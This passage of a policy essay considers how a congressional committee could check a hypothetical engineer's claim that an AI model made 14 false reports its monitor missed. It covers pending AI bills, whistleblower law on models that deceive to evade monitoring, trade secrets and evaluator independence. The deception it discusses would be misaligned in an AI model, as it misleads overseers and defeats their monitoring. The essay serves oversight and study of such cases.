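The study's question also differs from the one a committee would ask. Two doctors may disagree about which cancer trial to fund and still agree that a patient has cancer. But some technical judgements about AI, such as whether a new monitoring method will work on future models, are quite similar to judging a proposal. On such a question, a second adviser may give a different answer from the first. A committee would do better to have several advisers write down their views separately, then discuss them and say how confident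 they are, which would at least catch the misreadings.

The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the benchmark 60 per cent of the time, well below the human researchers. A model would therefore be a weak substitute for the experts a committee lacks, but it could still help with smaller jobs, such as finding the passages in a long log that a person should read.

### Three proposals in Congress

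Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other House members on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, noted that the July version would let the government suspend a model's development or release and override new state laws on some of the same subjects.

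Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two competing bills. Congress has passed none of the three. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

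The three Acts would help the committee check the invented disclosure in different ways. Under the FRONTIER Act, the committee could compare the engineer's claims with an audit, which would help if the auditor had examined the monitor. The MONITOR Act would have a regulator examine the model before release, so the committee could send the regulator the engineer's evidence and ask for its assessment. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator might already have seen the 14 runs, or could look them up the same day. That would help the committee most, because the evaluator would not depend on the company or the engineer to choose the transcripts.

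All three depend on the government having enough qualified people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses a different proposal for checking models before release, warns that such a requirement can be enforced only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. Private auditors who want their contracts renewed have a reason to be lenient, and the paper suggests that with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

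### Protecting the engineer

Better whistleblower protection would make the engineer more likely to come forward, but it would not help the committee judge her claims. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act developed from a June draft that included whistleblower protections from earlier bipartisan bills. Without a federal law, her protection depends largely on where she works.

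California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. The engineer tests models, so she probably qualifies, while a salesman who overheard her might not. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has violated the act. The law covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not name legislative committees, so she would be safer if she also took her evidence to the attorney general.

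The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the California and New York laws count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident. The June federal draft did not. The engineer describes similar behaviour, but California excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The company might therefore have no duty to report the 14 runs, and the state might never learn of them unless she disclosed them.

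California and New York also require large developers to publish safety protocols. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two states' bills, which included this requirement, while the legislatures were still considering them. The committee could ask whether the company promised in its protocol to investigate false reports before release. If it did and nobody investigated, the committee can show that the company broke its promise without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

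A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. It protects only reports of breaches, which could leave out warnings about a model that is dangerous but lawful. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it. A committee of the US Congress would need a subpoena and a cooperative engineer to do the same.

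### Keeping the company's secrets

The company may reply that its transcripts contain commercial secrets. They often do, since a rival could learn from them how the company trains and tests its models. To reduce this risk, the committee's advisers could read the transcripts in a secure room, on computers the company controls and without their phones, and show the company their notes so that it can remove trade secrets. Someone the company does not employ should settle disputes about removals, because the company could otherwise call an embarrassing finding a trade secret.

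A secure room can't prevent every leak. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company would have little remedy if a member read its secrets aloud in the chamber. The committee could show the raw transcripts to its advisers and only the conclusions to members. Members would then depend on their advisers, but that is less worrying than depending on the company.

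Cotra makes a better argument against relying on secrecy. Outside scientists can judge an evaluator only if they can see the evidence, so she wants investigators to publish as much as possible. A committee could combine secrecy and publication by releasing the number of false reports, the test method and a few harmless examples, and keeping the rest confidential. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to ask for the full METR report.

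### Who pays the advisers

Most people who understand frontier AI well have worked at the companies that build it, hope to work at one, or have friends who do. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised lasting access for outside evaluators "such as METR", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent, had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

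Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. The comparison with bank supervisors is also weak, because a bank cannot make its supervisor leave.

METR's record is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It said publicly that Anthropic's case was far from adequate, and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But nobody can know what a team without such ties would have written. Most of Gyges's criticism is about relying on METR alone to check claims, and a legislature could use METR's work without doing that.

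A ban on advisers with any connection to the industry would leave few people who know how the tests work. David Anderson had a similar difficulty when he needed someone who understood GCHQ's systems. A committee could instead exclude anyone with a current financial interest in an AI company, require advisers to declare friendships and past jobs, and bar them from working for the company under investigation for a year or two. It could also add a specialist from a neighbouring field, such as a statistician or a computer security researcher from a university. The experiment with the 600 tasks needs a statistician at least as much as it needs someone from an AI laboratory.

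Government evaluators who share a company's offices for years can also become too friendly with it. Moving them between companies would help, as would giving them the right to report directly to Congress if their managers ignored them.

### Cost and delay

Checking claims would cost little compared with what the companies spend. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so two such studies a year at each of five companies would need five or six full-time specialists. Computing might cost more than salaries, since METR's analysis at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free access to models. The proposed Congressional Office of Technology could probably afford the specialists if it got a budget near the $6 million last requested, but companies would have to provide the computing or Congress would have to pay for it.

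Delay is a more serious objection. If the government holds back a safe model for three months, people lose three months of whatever good it would have done, and a less careful competitor may gain ground. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also wouldn't start for 18 months, and by then the models that prompted the Act would be obsolete.

The committee can act before it finishes every check. Once its staff have the records, they could settle the engineer's factual claims in about a week. If the 14 false reports are real and the monitor missed them, the committee could ask the company to hold the release until specialists have run the deception experiment, which they might finish before the planned release date or a few weeks after it. If the company refuses, the committee can publish the refusal, but present federal law gives it no power to stop the release.
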